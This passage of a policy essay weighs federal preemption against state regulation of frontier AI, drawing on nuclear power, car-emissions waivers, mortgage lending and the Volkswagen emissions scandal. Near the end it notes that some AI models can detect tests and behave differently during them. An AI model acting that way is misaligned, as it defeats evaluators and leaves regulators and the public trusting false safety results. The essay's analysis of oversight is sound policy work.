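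Frontier AI and nuclear power both have few operators. An accident with either could kill many people in several states, and judging the danger takes rare expertise and some secret information. But a reactor stays where it is built, so a state can avoid much of the risk by refusing the plant. Refusing a data center gives a state no such protection from a dangerous model, so the economic powers that *Pacific Gas and Electric* left to the states would be much less useful for AI.

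The early history also shows the risk of relying on one regulator. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Minnesota tried to set much stricter limits on radioactive releases from a new reactor than the commission required. A federal appeals court struck down those limits in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year. By then the commission had proposed much tighter guidelines of its own, so the state's concern was reasonable. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the new NRC. The Commerce Department could face a similar conflict between promotion and safety over AI, because it is supposed to help American companies sell their technology abroad.

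Some state remedies survived federal control even in this field. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker, was contaminated with plutonium from an Oklahoma fuel plant in 1974. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5 to 4 that federal safety regulation did not rule out the $10 million in punitive damages a jury had awarded under state law. Congress could divide authority over frontier AI the same way, reserving safety standards for the federal government while letting injured people sue under state law.

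### Vehicle emissions: two standards at most

Cars are a better precedent for anyone who wants to keep a strict California law without allowing fifty versions of it. Carmakers opposed California's first exhaust limits in the 1960s, then argued that the state was a special case. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, they began asking for a national standard when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own rules. In 1967 Congress preempted the states but let California seek a waiver for stricter standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now has to grant the waiver unless the state fails one of a few legal tests. Since 1977, other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly.

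Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. More than a dozen states have adopted at least some of California's, and together with California they account for roughly 40% of the country's new car sales. New cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than those of the 1960s. No one can divide the credit precisely between federal and state regulators, but California gave Congress a tested standard to copy and gave carmakers an early reason to develop better equipment.

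The arrangement also gives the EPA considerable power over California. The agency refused a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2008, granted it in 2009, withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress canceled three waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended most sales of new gasoline cars in California by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules without a filibuster. The Senate passed the resolution on cars by 51 votes to 44, although the Senate parliamentarian and a congressional watchdog had concluded that the act did not apply to waivers. Trump signed all three resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day.

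A frontier AI law could let California set stricter rules than the federal ones and let other states choose which of the two to adopt. This would address the complaint about fifty different laws while leaving one state free to respond if Congress set the standard too low. But Congress would have to write California's right to do this into the statute, rather than make it depend on permission from an agency that answers to the president.

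The comparison with car emissions has limits. Carmakers could build a separate version for California, which frontier developers are unlikely to do. Engineers can also measure exhaust in a laboratory. Smog over Los Angeles gave California an unusually strong local reason to act. The state had experts on air pollution before the EPA existed, but it has no comparable lead over the federal government in testing AI models.

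### Mortgage lending: preemption before a crisis

Mortgages provide some of the best evidence on what happens when a federal regulator exempts companies from stricter state laws, though they aren't a dangerous technology in the usual sense. Around 2000, states began restricting predatory loans, which trap borrowers with high fees or payments they can't afford. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most such laws. Its weaker national rule barred them from lending mainly on the value of the borrower's home without considering whether the borrower could repay. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws.

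Researchers could therefore compare lenders working in the same states under different rules. Lei Ding, Roberto Quercia, Carolina Reid and Alan White (2012) found that after the exemption, at least some kinds of loan from exempt lenders became riskier in states with strong laws. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani (2017) estimated that, in states with predatory lending laws, the exemption raised yearly lending by 11% in the counties where national banks had the largest market share, compared with those where they had the smallest. House prices and employment rose faster as credit grew, then fell harder in the crash.

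These studies are good evidence that preemption made some lending worse, but they don't show that it caused the financial crisis. The head of the OCC pointed out that national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime loans in 2006. Many of the worst lenders were state-regulated companies that the exemption never covered, so plenty of states failed too. In 2010 Congress made it harder for the OCC to preempt state consumer law and ended the exemption for the banks' subsidiaries.

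The OCC also had a financial incentive to exempt national banks from state laws. It got most of its budget from fees paid by the banks it supervised, and banks could choose between a state and a national charter, so the exemptions helped it attract banks. A federal AI regulator would not compete with states for developers in this way, but a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals could be tempted to regulate them leniently.

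The mortgage case resembles a federal ceiling on AI rules mainly in that a federal rule replaced stronger state rules already in force. The main difference is that researchers could detect the effect of the mortgage rule, because there were millions of mortgages and many borrowers defaulted within a few years. If preemption made frontier AI slightly more dangerous, there might be no statistical sign of it before a disaster.

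### Who can test a frontier model?

The federal government's main technical body for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Someone could have combined these flaws with another attack to take control of computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

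CAISI is small for this job. Congress set aside at most $10 million for it in 2024, far less than a frontier developer spends on a single model. CAISI can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Keith reports that Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, questioned at the December debate whether federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. But CAISI can work with agencies that hold classified information no state has. Someone testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon needs that information to know which answers are correct. A state inspector without a clearance might not recognize a dangerous answer.

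State offices, by contrast, have legal powers but little ability to test models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*. The office has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but not with AI. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support AI research and safety testing, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee also noted that legislators had dropped independent audits from the bill to reduce opposition.

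| | CAISI | State offices under the frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Test models themselves | Yes, if the developer agrees | Little capacity so far |
| Use classified information | Yes, with other federal agencies | Rarely |
| Require incident reports | No | Yes |
| Seek penalties | No | Yes, through the attorney general |

California could hire some excellent researchers, since many of them already live there. Thirty or forty states would find this much harder, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and developers pay them very well. Expertise is therefore one of the strongest reasons for federal regulation, provided that Congress funds it, since preempting state laws now would not add any researchers to CAISI.

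Neither level is always faster. California passed SB 53 within about nine months of its introduction, while Congress has passed no frontier law. But the Texas legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so a danger discovered in July 2027 could wait until 2029 unless the governor called a special session. The federal executive can sometimes move faster than any legislature. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, while opposing state frontier laws, has restricted or delayed some advanced models on national security grounds. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but it is hard to check whether officials have good reasons when the evidence is secret.

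### Would a second regulator catch the first one's mistakes?

Suppose a federal regulator and a state regulator each miss 20% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of flaws will get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 20% will get past both, and the second regulator adds nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. For example, if half of each regulator's misses are flaws that neither could have found, and the rest are unrelated, about 11% will get past both.

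Having a second regulator helped a great deal in exposing Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but only after researchers had tested the cars in a different way. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The EPA and California's air regulator both missed it for years because they relied on similar laboratory tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust on the road and found that one car produced up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's engineers then designed new tests and pressed the company for explanations, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to both regulators in September 2015.

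The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all rely heavily on what developers write in their own frameworks and report about their own incidents, so a developer that honestly misunderstands its model could mislead all three states at once. Some AI models can also detect tests and behave differently during them, so two agencies running the same tests could both reach the wrong conclusion. CAISI's own tests and the outside audits in Illinois add more protection than another three states reading the same framework would.

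More regulators can also make safety worse if each relies on the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could backfire this way, because people take less care when they think somebody else is watching. A state office might approve a weak framework because it assumes CAISI has tested the model, while CAISI assumes the state has read the framework. Giving each regulator clear responsibilities would reduce this risk.

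Letting more regulators stop a release also means that more safe models will be blocked by mistake. If two regulators each wrongly block 5% of safe models, together they will block nearly 10%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. This is a serious problem for licensing but a minor one for laws that only require reports and audits. It would therefore be reasonable to let several governments demand information but give very few the power to stop a model.

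State mistakes are also easier to fix than federal ones, because Congress can overrule a state. When Vermont's rule on labeling genetically modified food took effect in 2016, Congress replaced it with a weaker national one within a month, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. Congress moved quickly because the food industry wanted a national rule and experts broadly agreed that the food was no riskier than any other. It might take much longer over AI, where experts disagree, but it could still overrule California. If Congress set a federal ceiling too low, California could only ask Congress to raise it.
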